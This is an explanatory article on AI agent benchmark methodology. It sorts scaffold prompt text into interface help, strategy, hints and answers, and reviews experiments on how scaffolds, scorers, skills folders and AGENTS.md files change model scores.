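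But the expected difference was small. Judging from the reported figures, a 24-point difference on the entrance exam corresponds to about 1.4 marks in the school-leaving average, which had a standard deviation of about 9. If the whole gain from coaching had been undeserved, uncoached students should have averaged about 1.4 marks more than coached students with the same exam score. With only 67 uncoached students, the standard error of that comparison is roughly 1.1 marks, so the experiment would probably have missed the difference. The uncoached students did do slightly better than their scores predicted. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that coaching didn't substantially change the ranking among students who took the course, but much weaker evidence that their scores were comparable with everyone else's.

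Earlier research reviewed by Allalouf and Ben Shakhar suggests that the kind of coaching matters. In two studies of children who had never seen a particular reasoning test, a short introduction to it made their scores match their teachers' judgements or school results more closely, as one would expect if unfamiliarity had lowered some of their scores. A 1965 study of long preparatory programmes for military academies and selective colleges found much larger gains, of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Students from the programmes with the biggest gains later did worse at college than their scores predicted.

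### What carries over to models

The human studies need control groups because a student who has taken a course can't sit the exam as if the course had never happened. A model can be rerun with no memory of the first attempt, as long as the scaffold hasn't stored any notes. The evaluator can therefore give model B the same 100 tasks with the bare prompt and again with the longer one, without having to subtract a retest gain or adjust for keener students. The results may still differ by chance, since a model may act differently each time, and a fresh start doesn't erase anything the model learned about the tasks in training.

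Selection bias also affects comparisons between entries on a public leaderboard. A team that writes pages of careful advice may also pay for more computation or more attempts, as students who buy coaching tend to do more homework.

The small effect of coaching on students doesn't carry over to models. Students have to learn a technique over many hours and then remember it under pressure. A model can follow several pages of instructions as soon as it reads them, and the scaffold can repeat them at every step, like notes taken into an exam. The effect could therefore be far larger than 0.26 standard deviations. It could also be close to zero for a model that already works the way the instructions describe, as with the invented model A.

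The four accounts are still useful, with one change. Adding text to a prompt doesn't alter what the model learned in training, so a higher score can't be evidence of lasting growth in its ability. Help with the interface resembles familiarity with the format. A hint about which edge cases the hidden tests check is a trick, and "Faults in this project usually start in the rounding code" is test-specific knowledge. "Test edge cases" is harder to classify because it is good advice for almost any repair, but the model has it only while it is in the prompt.

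The findings on practice tests suggest that if the advice in a prompt came from earlier attempts at the benchmark's own tasks, the evaluator should also test that advice on new tasks of the same kind. Only a gain that carries over to the new tasks is likely to be useful elsewhere.

Finally, a gain in percentage points cannot be compared directly with an effect size in standard deviations. To express B's gain of 20 percentage points as g, the evaluator would have to choose which of several standard deviations to divide it by. The standard deviation of individual pass-or-fail results is about 0.49 at pass rates of 40% and 60%, which gives an effect of about 0.4. If the pass rates of a group of comparable models had a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect would be 2. The second calculation is closer to the human studies, which divide by the spread among test-takers, but its result depends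 on which models the evaluator puts in the group.

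## Listing the help a scaffold gives and who makes each decision

Before rerunning a model with and without a piece of advice, an evaluator has to find the advice. Some of it is in the prompt, and some is in tool descriptions. Some help isn't written as advice, because the scaffold's code makes the choice before the model can. An audit of a scaffold should therefore produce one list of the help in the text the model reads, and another of the decisions that come up during a run and who makes each one.

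### Sorting the text

The evaluator should work from the complete text that a model received in a real run, because a prompt template may show little of it. In the documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, the prompt template for a small version of SWE-bench Verified is just a placeholder for the question. The sample task record includes a field for hints and the test code, but the evaluator can tell which of these reach the model only from the assembled prompt.

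Tool descriptions belong in the audit too. For its SWE-bench runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic included instructions in the command-line tool's description for escaping special characters and a note that there was no internet access. All of that is interface help, unlike the hidden workflows mentioned earlier.

Dai and colleagues measure a scaffold's complexity by counting its tools and the tokens in its system prompt, first user prompt and tool descriptions. This gives a quick idea of how much there is to audit. It can't replace reading the text, since a line about the action format counts the same as an equally long hint about the bug.

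Each line then goes into one of five classes. The examples below use the invented bill-splitting program, which loses a cent on some bills and refunds.

| Class | What the line provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface help | What anyone would need to take the test | "Type DONE to submit" |
| General working habit | Advice that suits almost any task | "Check your work before you finish" |
| Domain strategy | A method for this kind of work | "Reproduce the bug before editing the code" |
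| Task hint | A pointer to something in this particular task | "Have a look at refunds" |
| Answer | Part of the solution or of the hidden tests | "Hand out negative leftovers as well" |

The three middle classes are strategy text. Lines near the bottom of the table leave the model less to work out on a single task, but a general habit or a domain strategy can affect every task in the benchmark.

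The last class is rare in prompts written in good faith, though researchers sometimes include it on purpose. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) examines how much different pieces of information help coding agents. One of its prompts lists every place in the code that needs editing and attributes the list to the agent's "colleagues". An agent given that prompt no longer has to find the fault, though it still has to write the repair.

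Many lines are harder to place. It helps to ask whether a competent newcomer would need the line to take the test, or whether it gives away something the test asks them to work out. For software repair, the newcomer is a good programmer who has never seen this benchmark. That person couldn't work out the submission command through skill alone, but should think of edge cases without a reminder.

*SWE-Edit* (2026), a paper on how coding agents edit files, used a prompt with several lines worth testing this way. One tells the agent that someone has already made the necessary changes to the test files. The newcomer couldn't have known that, so the line is interface help.

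Another line supplies code that makes a test script load the project's local copy instead of an installed version. Python programmers run into this problem in ordinary work, and noticing it is arguably part of the job. But if the problem exists only because of how the evaluator set up the container, the line corrects a flaw in the test setup and counts as interface help. The line also assumes that the agent will write a script to reproduce the error, which is domain strategy. The evaluator could keep a plain statement that two copies exist and remove the rest.

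People will disagree about lines like this one, so it helps to have two people sort the prompt separately and then discuss their differences, referring to the written claim about the score. If the claim is only that a model can carry out a repair plan, a line that supplies the plan is no longer a problem.

### A minimal prompt, annotated

The scaffold mini-SWE-agent has a reputation for being minimal, and Dai and colleagues reprint part of its task template. The table summarizes each instruction and classifies it for a benchmark presented as a measure of autonomous software repair.

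| Instruction | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Go step by step, so that you can iterate | General working habit | Suits almost any long task |
| 1. Find and read the relevant files | General working habit | Amounts to looking before acting |
| 2. Write a script that reproduces the issue | Domain strategy | A standard debugging method |
| 3. Edit the code to resolve the issue | Interface help | Restates the task |
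| 4. Run the script again to verify the fix | Domain strategy | Completes the method in step 2 |
| 5. Test edge cases | Domain strategy | A programmer should think of this |
| 6. Submit with a set command, on its own | Interface help | Nobody could guess the command |
| Give exactly one action per reply, in triple backticks | Interface help | The format the scaffold can read |
| Directory changes don't last from one action to the next | Interface help | A quirk of this scaffold |

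Five of the nine instructions are strategy text. None of them is a task hint or an answer. Dai and colleagues believe the workflow also creates a risk of leaking task data, but these lines contain nothing about any particular bug. If there is a leak, it is indirect. Someone may have chosen this workflow because it did well on these tasks.

An evaluator who removed the strategy text by deleting the whole "Recommended Workflow" block would also delete the submission command in step 6, leaving the agent with no way to finish. Deleting only step 2 would still leave a hint of the strategy, because step 4 mentions "your script".

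Other prompts prescribe much more of the method. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) follows the prompt of OpenHands, another public coding scaffold, which divides a repair into numbered phases with several steps each. The agent has to list the places where the fault might be, choose the most likely one, look at how the project's existing tests work, write a script that reproduces the fault, run it and adjust it. Before changing any code, it also has to explain the problem and the best practices that apply. Nearly all of this is domain strategy, and it leaves the model very few choices of method.

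Short prompt additions can matter as well. When Anthropic reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it disclosed "a minor prompt addition" of two sentences. In the first, Anthropic asked the model to use its tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", which encourages persistence, a general working habit. In the second, it asked the model to write its own tests before attempting the problem, which is domain strategy because it's a well-known programming method. Readers know that the score includes this advice, but they can't tell from the announcement how much the advice affected the score, because Anthropic didn't give a score without it.

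The same announcement covers τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where Anthropic added text to the airline and telecom instructions to target Claude's "known failure modes". This text counts as a lessons section because it is advice based on how the model failed earlier. Anthropic described the text but didn't quote it, so an outside auditor can't tell whether it was a reminder about format or closer to a task hint, and should record it as "unknown".

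Anthropic also changed the prompt for the simulated telecom customer, which had been ending conversations incorrectly. The change probably fixed a fault in the test, but it should still go on the list because other models' scores may come from runs with the original prompt.

### Who makes each decision

The second list covers every choice during a run that could change its result. For each choice, the evaluator notes whether the model makes it freely, the model makes it with advice from the prompt, or code makes it.

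A scaffold can let the model decide when to stop, or it can steer that decision through the prompt. In Anthropic's scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model worked until it decided it had finished or ran out of room for more text. The code set only an outer limit. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on condensing the long histories of agents, includes a prompt with the warning "Running additional tests after a plausible fix wastes budget." The model can still run more tests, but whoever wrote the prompt has largely made that decision.

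The scaffold's code can also choose which of the model's attempts to submit. For a second Claude Sonnet 4.5 result, Anthropic had the model attempt each task several times in parallel, discarded attempts that broke the project's visible tests, and used a separate scoring model to pick the best remaining attempt. The score rose from 77.2% to 82.0%.

Decisions about how to handle errors are easier to miss. Zhang and colleagues found that the four scaffolds of the original τ-bench treat the same mistake differently. If the model writes a badly formed tool call, one scaffold ends the run and another lets the model continue. An evaluator would have to read the code to find this out.

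A language model can help with the reading. Zhang and colleagues had one read the source code of three scaffolds and propose who made each of 15 decisions. It got 13 or 14 right in each of three attempts, which is good enough for a first draft that a person should then check.

### Replacing the model with a script

Replacing the model with a short script that follows fixed rules is a simple way to test whether a score depends mostly on the scaffold or the tasks rather than the model. If the script scores about as well as a leading model, the score can't be a good measure of model capability.

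In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a do-nothing agent on the airline part of τ-bench. It succeeded on 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer accepted an empty response as a correct refusal. Zhu and colleagues hold that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. The refusal tasks don't meet this standard, because the do-nothing agent passed them without being able to look up a rule.

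The problem varies within a single benchmark. In the retail part of τ-bench, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes only 5 of 115 tasks, or about 4%.

A do-nothing agent mainly exposes weak tasks and weak scoring. A script can expose a scaffold that does the work itself, but only if the script runs inside the scaffold or copies its rules. On ComtradeBench, the script mentioned earlier scored within a point of two leading models. A low script score would be less informative, because the scaffold might still handle most of the task and leave only details that any competent model could supply.

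### ComtradeBench at three levels

ComtradeBench gives an agent a query and a simulated online database. The agent has to fetch every page of results, retry requests that fail temporarily, remove duplicate records, drop rows that only contain totals, and submit the cleaned records with a log of its work. The database deliberately generates the faults from a number called a seed, so anyone can reproduce them and work out exactly which records are correct.

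The original scaffold did nearly all of this in code. Zhang and colleagues built two alternatives that hand decisions back to the model and named the three levels L0, L1 and L2.

| Decision | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after a fault, or skip the page | Scaffold | Model | Model |
| Fetch the remaining pages | Scaffold | Scaffold | Model |
| Remove duplicates | Scaffold | Scoring code | Model |
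| Drop rows of totals | Scaffold | Scoring code | Model |
| Write out and submit the records | Scaffold | Scaffold | Model |

The original scorer was also flawed. It compared the number of submitted records with the number the submission declared and gave credit for a tidy log, but it never checked the records against the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, an empty submission with a tidy log scored 0.648. A set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as a perfect set.

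Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second scorer based on the correct records. It uses a standard measure called F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of submitted records that are right) and recall *R* (the share of the right records that the agent submitted):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Under this scorer, duplicates and totals count as errors, and invented records score 0.

Using two scaffolds and two scorers made it possible to test whether fixing only the scaffold or only the scorer would be enough. Seven models each attempted the task with duplicate records five times at L0 and five at L2, and both scorers marked every attempt.

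At L0, all seven models scored 0.987 with the original scorer and 1.000 with the new one. Their submissions were byte-for-byte identical, so no scorer could have distinguished them.

At L2, the submissions differed:

| Model | L2, original scorer | L2, new scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
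| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The original scorer rated GPT-5 well below Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both submitted perfect records every time. It also gave Llama more than half marks for submissions with nothing correct in them. Only L2 combined with the new scorer separated the models by the quality of their work.

Zhang and colleagues then ran eight models at L2 on five tasks, with ten seeds per task. Average F1 ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5 failed completely in one run, while Haiku's worst result was 0.787. This difference in reliability could not appear when the scaffold handled every fault.

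The contrast with L0 is a little less stark than the tie at the top of the original leaderboard suggests. Over all ten original tasks, Llama averaged 89.3, GPT-5 93.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 97.5. One task, whose database became harder as the agent succeeded, produced a 79-point spread between systems. On one task in ten, that spread can move an average by 7.9 points, nearly the whole gap between Llama and Sonnet. So the original scaffold hid the differences between models on most tasks, but not all.

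### A condition for crediting the model

From this case Zhang and colleagues derive a condition that applies to any agentic benchmark: every decision the benchmark claims to measure must be among the decisions left to the model. In symbols, if *D*<sub>claimed</sub> is the set of decisions in the claim and *D*<sub>model</sub> is the set that the model makes,

*D*<sub>claimed</sub> ⊆ *D*<sub>model</sub>.

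At L0, ComtradeBench claimed to test how reliably models retry, fetch pages and remove duplicates, but the model did none of these. An evaluator can fix such a mismatch either by giving the decisions back to the model or by keeping the scaffold and presenting the score as a result for the whole system.

The condition is necessary because a model can't earn credit for a choice somebody else made. Checking it requires both of the audit's lists. In mini-SWE-agent, for example, the model issues the command that reproduces a bug, so an evaluator who read only the code would count reproducing the bug as the model's decision, but the annotated prompt shows that the idea came from step 2 of the prompt.

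Leaving a decision to the model isn't sufficient, however. Let *A* be the action the model chooses and *Y* the result. The score carries information about the decision only if the choice varies and makes a difference:

Var(*A*) > 0, and E[*Y* | *A* = *a*₁] ≠ E[*Y* | *A* = *a*₂] for some pair of actions.

L1 failed the first part. It let the model choose whether to retry or skip a page after a fault, but retrying carried no penalty, and three models never skipped in 120 runs. All three recovered the same share of the records, 0.832. More runs would not have shown which model was better at deciding when to skip.

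In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues made requests scarce. The agent had eight requests for five pages, and in half of the runs the limit dropped to five partway through. Models now skipped 38 times in 120 runs. But after the limit dropped, the agent still gained nothing by choosing well, because retrying a failed page used up the request for another one, so it lost a page either way. In versions with four requests to spare even after the drop, retrying again had almost no downside. The choice could distinguish between models only when requests were scarce but not exhausted.

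Simple scripts can detect this problem before an evaluator pays for any model runs. One script always retries, another always skips, and a third skips only when requests are running low. If all three score equally well, the decision has no effect on the score. In the follow-up, the script that always retried lost more as the limit fell than any of the models did, so the loss came mostly from having fewer requests and was little evidence of the models' judgement.

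### When the barest scaffold tests copying

Zhang and colleagues point out a weakness in their L2 results. At L2, a model has to write out every cleaned record again in a single submission, and it can fail at this mechanical copying even after making all the right decisions.

That seems to be what happened to Llama. It fetched about 83% of the records at L1, where the scaffold wrote the final file, but submitted no records at L2. Qwen never produced a valid submission. Their scores of 0 are therefore poor evidence about how they handle faults or duplicates.

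A task with 750 records shows the problem even more clearly. Each record takes about 54 tokens to write, so a full submission needs roughly 40,000. The models had an output limit of 6,000 tokens, or 12,000 for those that reason at length before answering. Even a perfect agent could have submitted only 15% of the records under the lower limit and 30% under the higher one, which caps F1 at 0.26 and 0.46 respectively. The best model averaged 0.127, and Claude Fable 5, which ranked first on the other tasks, averaged 0.043. Zhang and colleagues left this task out of the main results.

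Taking away help can therefore add difficulty unrelated to the ability being measured. A better scaffold for measuring that ability would leave the decisions to the model and handle the copying, for example by letting the model submit a list of record numbers. Zhang and colleagues suggest this but haven't yet tested it.

The results for GPT-4o raise a similar question about interface help. On the task with duplicates, it opened every run by asking for page 0, although the pages start at 1. The database rejected the request and marked the error as retryable, as it did for temporary faults. In 14 of 30 runs, GPT-4o eventually tried page 1 and submitted a perfect set of records each time. In the other 16, it repeated the request between four and nine times, then gave up and submitted nothing.

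GPT-4o failed to recover from a misleading error message in these runs, but it never failed to remove a duplicate. That is a fair result if the benchmark is meant to measure recovery from errors. But if the task is meant to measure the handling of duplicates, the prompt should include the fact that page numbers start at 1, because a competent newcomer would need to know it.

### How far the τ-bench evidence goes

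So far, Zhang and colleagues have moved decisions from scaffold to model only on their own stylised benchmark, ComtradeBench. They examined τ-bench in a more limited way, and its scorer passed their checks. It gave full marks to a recorded successful run and none to the same run with a wrong database entry.

The change in rankings mentioned earlier comes from a test of three models on the same 15 retail tasks with each of the four scaffolds. The scaffolds differ in how the model specifies its actions and whether the prompt includes worked examples.

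| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o tied for first place when run with the act scaffold and came last with react. Its score was 0.267 lower with react than with tool-calling, a difference of only four tasks out of 15. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one of the 12 model-scaffold combinations without changing anything, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was not statistically significant for any of the three models.

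The changes in ranking could therefore be luck. The low scores with react are more convincing, because all three models did worst with it. But the four scaffolds differ in several ways at once, so the table can't show which difference caused them. To find out, an evaluator has to change one item on the list at a time.

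## How much strategy text in the prompt moves scores

Several experiments keep the model and tasks the same and change little besides the written guidance. Their results range from gains of more than 30 percentage points to losses of 17, so an evaluator can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount for guidance.

### The same tasks with and without expert guidance

Several companies' agents can now open "skills", folders of written instructions for a particular kind of work that may also hold scripts, templates and reference files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 pairings of a model with a scaffold on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without access to a folder of skills put together by specialists. Each pairing attempted every task three times per condition, for 9,396 runs in total, and automatic tests marked the results.

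The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Every pairing of model and scaffold improved. The gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, even though both models ran in the same scaffold, OpenHands.

A model that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also report a normalized gain. If *p*₀ is the pass rate without skills and *p*₁ the pass rate with them,

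normalized gain = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀).

The skills raised GPT-5.5's score in OpenHands from 51.5% to 67.3%. That is a normalized gain of 15.8/48.5, or about 0.33, which means they removed about a third of its failures.

The gains also differed between fields:

| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0 | 70.8 | 14 |
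| Media and content | 24.1 | 23.3 | 47.4 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 8 |

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by what models learn in training, which covers programming and mathematics well but not the working procedures of a hydrologist. The explanation is plausible, but each field has only 5 to 16 tasks, so a few of them can shift its average a lot. On one task, the agents passed once in 54 runs without skills and 51 times with them. In a field of 14 tasks, that task alone would add 6.6 points to the average gain.

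The average probably overstates how much skills would help on tasks in general. While building the benchmark, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which results did not measurably differ between the two conditions. That makes sense for a benchmark that compares skills, but the 16.6 points therefore come only from tasks on which guidance was already known to matter.

Not all of the gain from skills comes from strategy text. Li and colleagues examined the skills behind the ten largest gains and found ready-made scripts with well-chosen settings, the right data sources, and the file formats that the tests check. A script completes part of the task in code, and specifying the required file format helps the model with the interface.

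Researchers also disagree about how close the skills come to giving away answers. Li and colleagues required every skill to cover a class of problems, and rejected submissions that leaked expected outputs or commands from the reference solution. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that the skills still often amount to a step-by-step solution. For example, one task asks for the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations, and its three skills together leave an agent little to work out. They explain how to download the water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting flood days.

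Results from different releases of SkillsBench are not comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) traces changes to the task set and notes that some retained tasks now have different instructions, skills or environments.

### Guidance the agent has to find

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on skills comes from tests in which someone picked the right skill for the task. Liu and colleagues made this help less convenient in stages. They ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times per condition with each of three models, each in its own usual scaffold. In the harder conditions, the agent had to search a collection of 34,198 public skills.

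| Guidance | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Kimi K2.5 (%) | Qwen3.5-397B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert skills, with an order to read them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Expert skills, to read or ignore | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Search of a collection that includes the expert skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Search of a collection without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

The gap between the first two rows matters when advice goes directly into a prompt. When Claude could choose whether to open the expert skills, it opened all of them in only 49% of runs. Text in a prompt is always in the model's context, so a test with optional folders may understate the effect of putting the same text in the prompt. The gap was almost 10 points for Qwen and zero for Kimi. Li and colleagues tested other models and found that failing to open the skills was usually not the main problem.

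When the models could find only loosely relevant skills, Claude scored 3 points higher than it did without skills, while Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower. Each score comes from 252 runs, so differences of one to three points could easily be chance. Claude also opened a skill in just 16% of its runs with these skills available. It is therefore safer to conclude that generic advice did very little for any of the three models than to infer, as Liu and colleagues do, that stronger models are better at ignoring unhelpful material.

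Liu and colleagues also tested Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks come with no expert skills. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.7% without guidance, 61.4% with skills it found in the collection, and 65.5% after it had refined them. The last figure includes more than the effect of text, because the agent refined the skills by trying the task, judging its own attempt without seeing the tests, and then writing new guidance for itself. The practice attempt might have helped even without any skills, but the experiment has no condition to measure this.

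The middle figure is cleaner and shows a gain of 3.7 points. Kimi gained 4.0 points from the same step, while Qwen lost 0.5. When Claude improved the skills without seeing the task they were for, its pass rate was 63.3%.

### From formatting checks to clue books

Developers have also tested their own prompt additions. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark sets work tasks such as preparing a report or a slide deck, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. GPT-5 lost many of these comparisons because of obvious formatting errors. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote a prompt telling it to turn every page or slide into an image, look for defects and fix them before submitting.

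When the prompt told agents to inspect their own pages, the share that did so rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of the PDFs, vanished, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate against the professionals rose by 5 points. GPT-5 could already inspect its pages but seldom did so without the instruction.

The prompt is a lessons section because people wrote it after seeing how the model had failed, although OpenAI says it is not fitted to any particular question. A few of its lines are closer to interface help, such as one banning a type of hyphen that displays badly on some computers.

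Patwardhan and colleagues also cut the task descriptions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the work. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter descriptions. Because the cuts removed both facts and advice, the result can't show how much of the decline came from losing the advice.

Anthropic tested a tool with and without instructions for using it. The "think" tool lets a model write down its reasoning between actions. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 33.2% of first attempts without the tool and 40.4% with it. Adding a prompt with worked examples of how to reason about a customer's request raised this to 58.4%. (The text of Anthropic's post gives the first and last figures as 37.0% and 57.0%.) The prompt therefore added about 18 of the 25 points gained. Anthropic didn't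 test the prompt without the tool, so the prompt's effect may depend on the tool.

The baseline score is also hard to interpret, because an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. In the retail part, where the rules are simpler, adding the tool alone raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%.

#### Working in small steps

PaperBench, another OpenAI benchmark, asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) noticed that most models stopped long before their 12 hours were up. They built a second version of the scaffold that encouraged the model, through its prompt, to work piece by piece and prevented it from ending the run early.

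| Model | Original scaffold (%) | Small-steps version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |

The change almost doubled o1's score and lowered Claude's by about 5 points, which reversed their order. The standard errors are all below one point, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. For o1 and o3-mini, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the prompt and how much from the longer runs. Claude had rarely stopped early in the original scaffold, so the new prompt is the more likely cause of its decline. Starace and colleagues suspect that the wording suited OpenAI's models better.

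#### Hints for old games

Much more specific help produced some of the largest effects. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Each model played every game once without help and once with the complete official hint booklets in its prompt, for up to 500 steps each time. The booklets give graded and often cryptic hints about particular puzzles, not a walkthrough, so they are task hints under the audit's classes. The score is the share of a game's essential checkpoints that the model reached, averaged across games.

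| Model | Without booklets (%) | With booklets (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 37.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0 | 18.1 | 6.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini scored almost the same without the booklets but 28 points apart with them. The longer prompt opened a gap here, whereas it closed one in the example of the invented models A and B. To use a booklet, a model has to find the relevant hint in a long document, interpret it and apply it to the current state of the game. Weaker models seem to have trouble with that. The score with booklets partly measures this skill, which is useful in itself but different from solving a puzzle without hints.

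### Advice that changes the work but not the score

Programmers often put an AGENTS.md file in a project to tell coding agents how the code is organised, which tools to use and what conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects with such files and ran four coding agents on them, with and without the file.

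Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). Files the agents generated for themselves lowered it by 2 points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, again not significantly. They also made runs at least 20% more expensive on average.

The agents did follow the files. They ran more tests, searched more of the code and used the tools the files recommended. Agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. A transcript that shows an agent following its instructions is therefore not evidence that the instructions raised its score.

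Many of these files mostly describe the project, which the agents could learn about from the code. Folder descriptions did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini spent extra steps finding and reading the AGENTS.md file, although the scaffold had already put its contents in the prompt.

The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. A gain of 2.4 points with a *p*-value of 0.21 implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −1 to +6 points. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that an ordinary significance test can't confirm that an effect is absent. That requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within a range of effects judged beforehand to be too small to matter.

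*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports a null result from 180 runs of an agent in hacking contests. Skills raised the agent's success rate by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to +24.6. The interval includes both zero and the 18.9-point gain that Li and colleagues found for cybersecurity. The paper suggests that guidance adds little when the environment gives detailed feedback on each action, because the agent can then work out what to do by trial and error. That would explain some of the variation between fields, but 180 runs are too few to show that skills didn't help in this case.

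### Advice that does harm

In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills than without them. The largest decline was 7.4 points, or four fewer passes in 54 runs, so the decline on any single task could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also read pairs of runs to see what had gone wrong. Some skills prescribed an elaborate procedure for a job that didn't need one. Others replaced a better method the model would have used by default, or told the agent to use a specialised program it couldn't debug.

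*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) found larger losses in software work. It began with 98 public skills, each matched to a real project. A few skills added steps that the agent would otherwise have skipped, and the best of these raised the pass rate by 17.7 points. The worst skill lowered it by 17.0 points because agents copied its template even where the task explicitly asked for something else. The extremes of a large set of comparisons tend to exaggerate the true range, because luck helps produce them. The explanation for the loss is still useful, because an evaluator can look for the copied template in the record of a run.

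An average can also hide harm on some tasks. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) estimated the effects of individual rules on GPT-5.1 in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. One rule required the agent to check that the names in a note matched its contacts before requesting money. On tasks about sharing expenses, where names were ambiguous, the rule's estimated effect was +0.50. On tasks that involved only one app, it was −0.67, because the agent wasted effort on irrelevant contacts. The average over all tasks was −0.03, so an evaluator who deleted the rule and compared only the overall scores would conclude that it did nothing.

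In SkillsBench, scores rose less when tasks came with a lot of guidance. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Compact skills raised scores by 19.0 points and standard-length skills by 21.5, while comprehensive documentation raised them by only 0.7. These comparisons are between different tasks, and the tasks with the most documentation may also be the hardest to help with, so the results don't prove that shortening a long skill would improve it.

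### The advice or the extra text?

Adding guidance also makes a prompt longer, and the extra length alone might change a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control with an equal amount of irrelevant text. Two smaller experiments partly make up for the missing control.

*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) gave models 300 logic problems with several versions of a written procedure. Qwen-14B, a fairly small model, solved 57% without one. The correct procedure added 17 points and a paraphrase of it added 14. Irrelevant text added 1 point, as did a procedure with the same title but different contents, so this model's gain came from the procedure's content rather than the length of the added text.

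However, a deliberately misleading version of the procedure still added 15 points, which is hard to explain if the model was just following the instructions. GPT-5-mini consistently did worse with altered guidance that most of the other models could handle.

The second experiment, in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), used an agent with tools. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same intended scope, one useful and one harmful, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks with each kind. It succeeded on 23% of tasks without skills, 40% with the useful ones and 20% with the harmful ones. The 17-point gain disappeared when the advice was bad, so it can't have come simply from having more text in the prompt. The paper gives only overall rates, not the per-task results needed to calculate a confidence interval.

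Useful guidance seems to work mainly by getting an agent to follow a more reliable procedure. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared runs before and after agents loaded a skill and attributed 65.7% of the effect to this "procedural anchoring" and 4.5% to new facts. An agent that benefits in this way may already know every step but fail to follow them all in order without the guidance.

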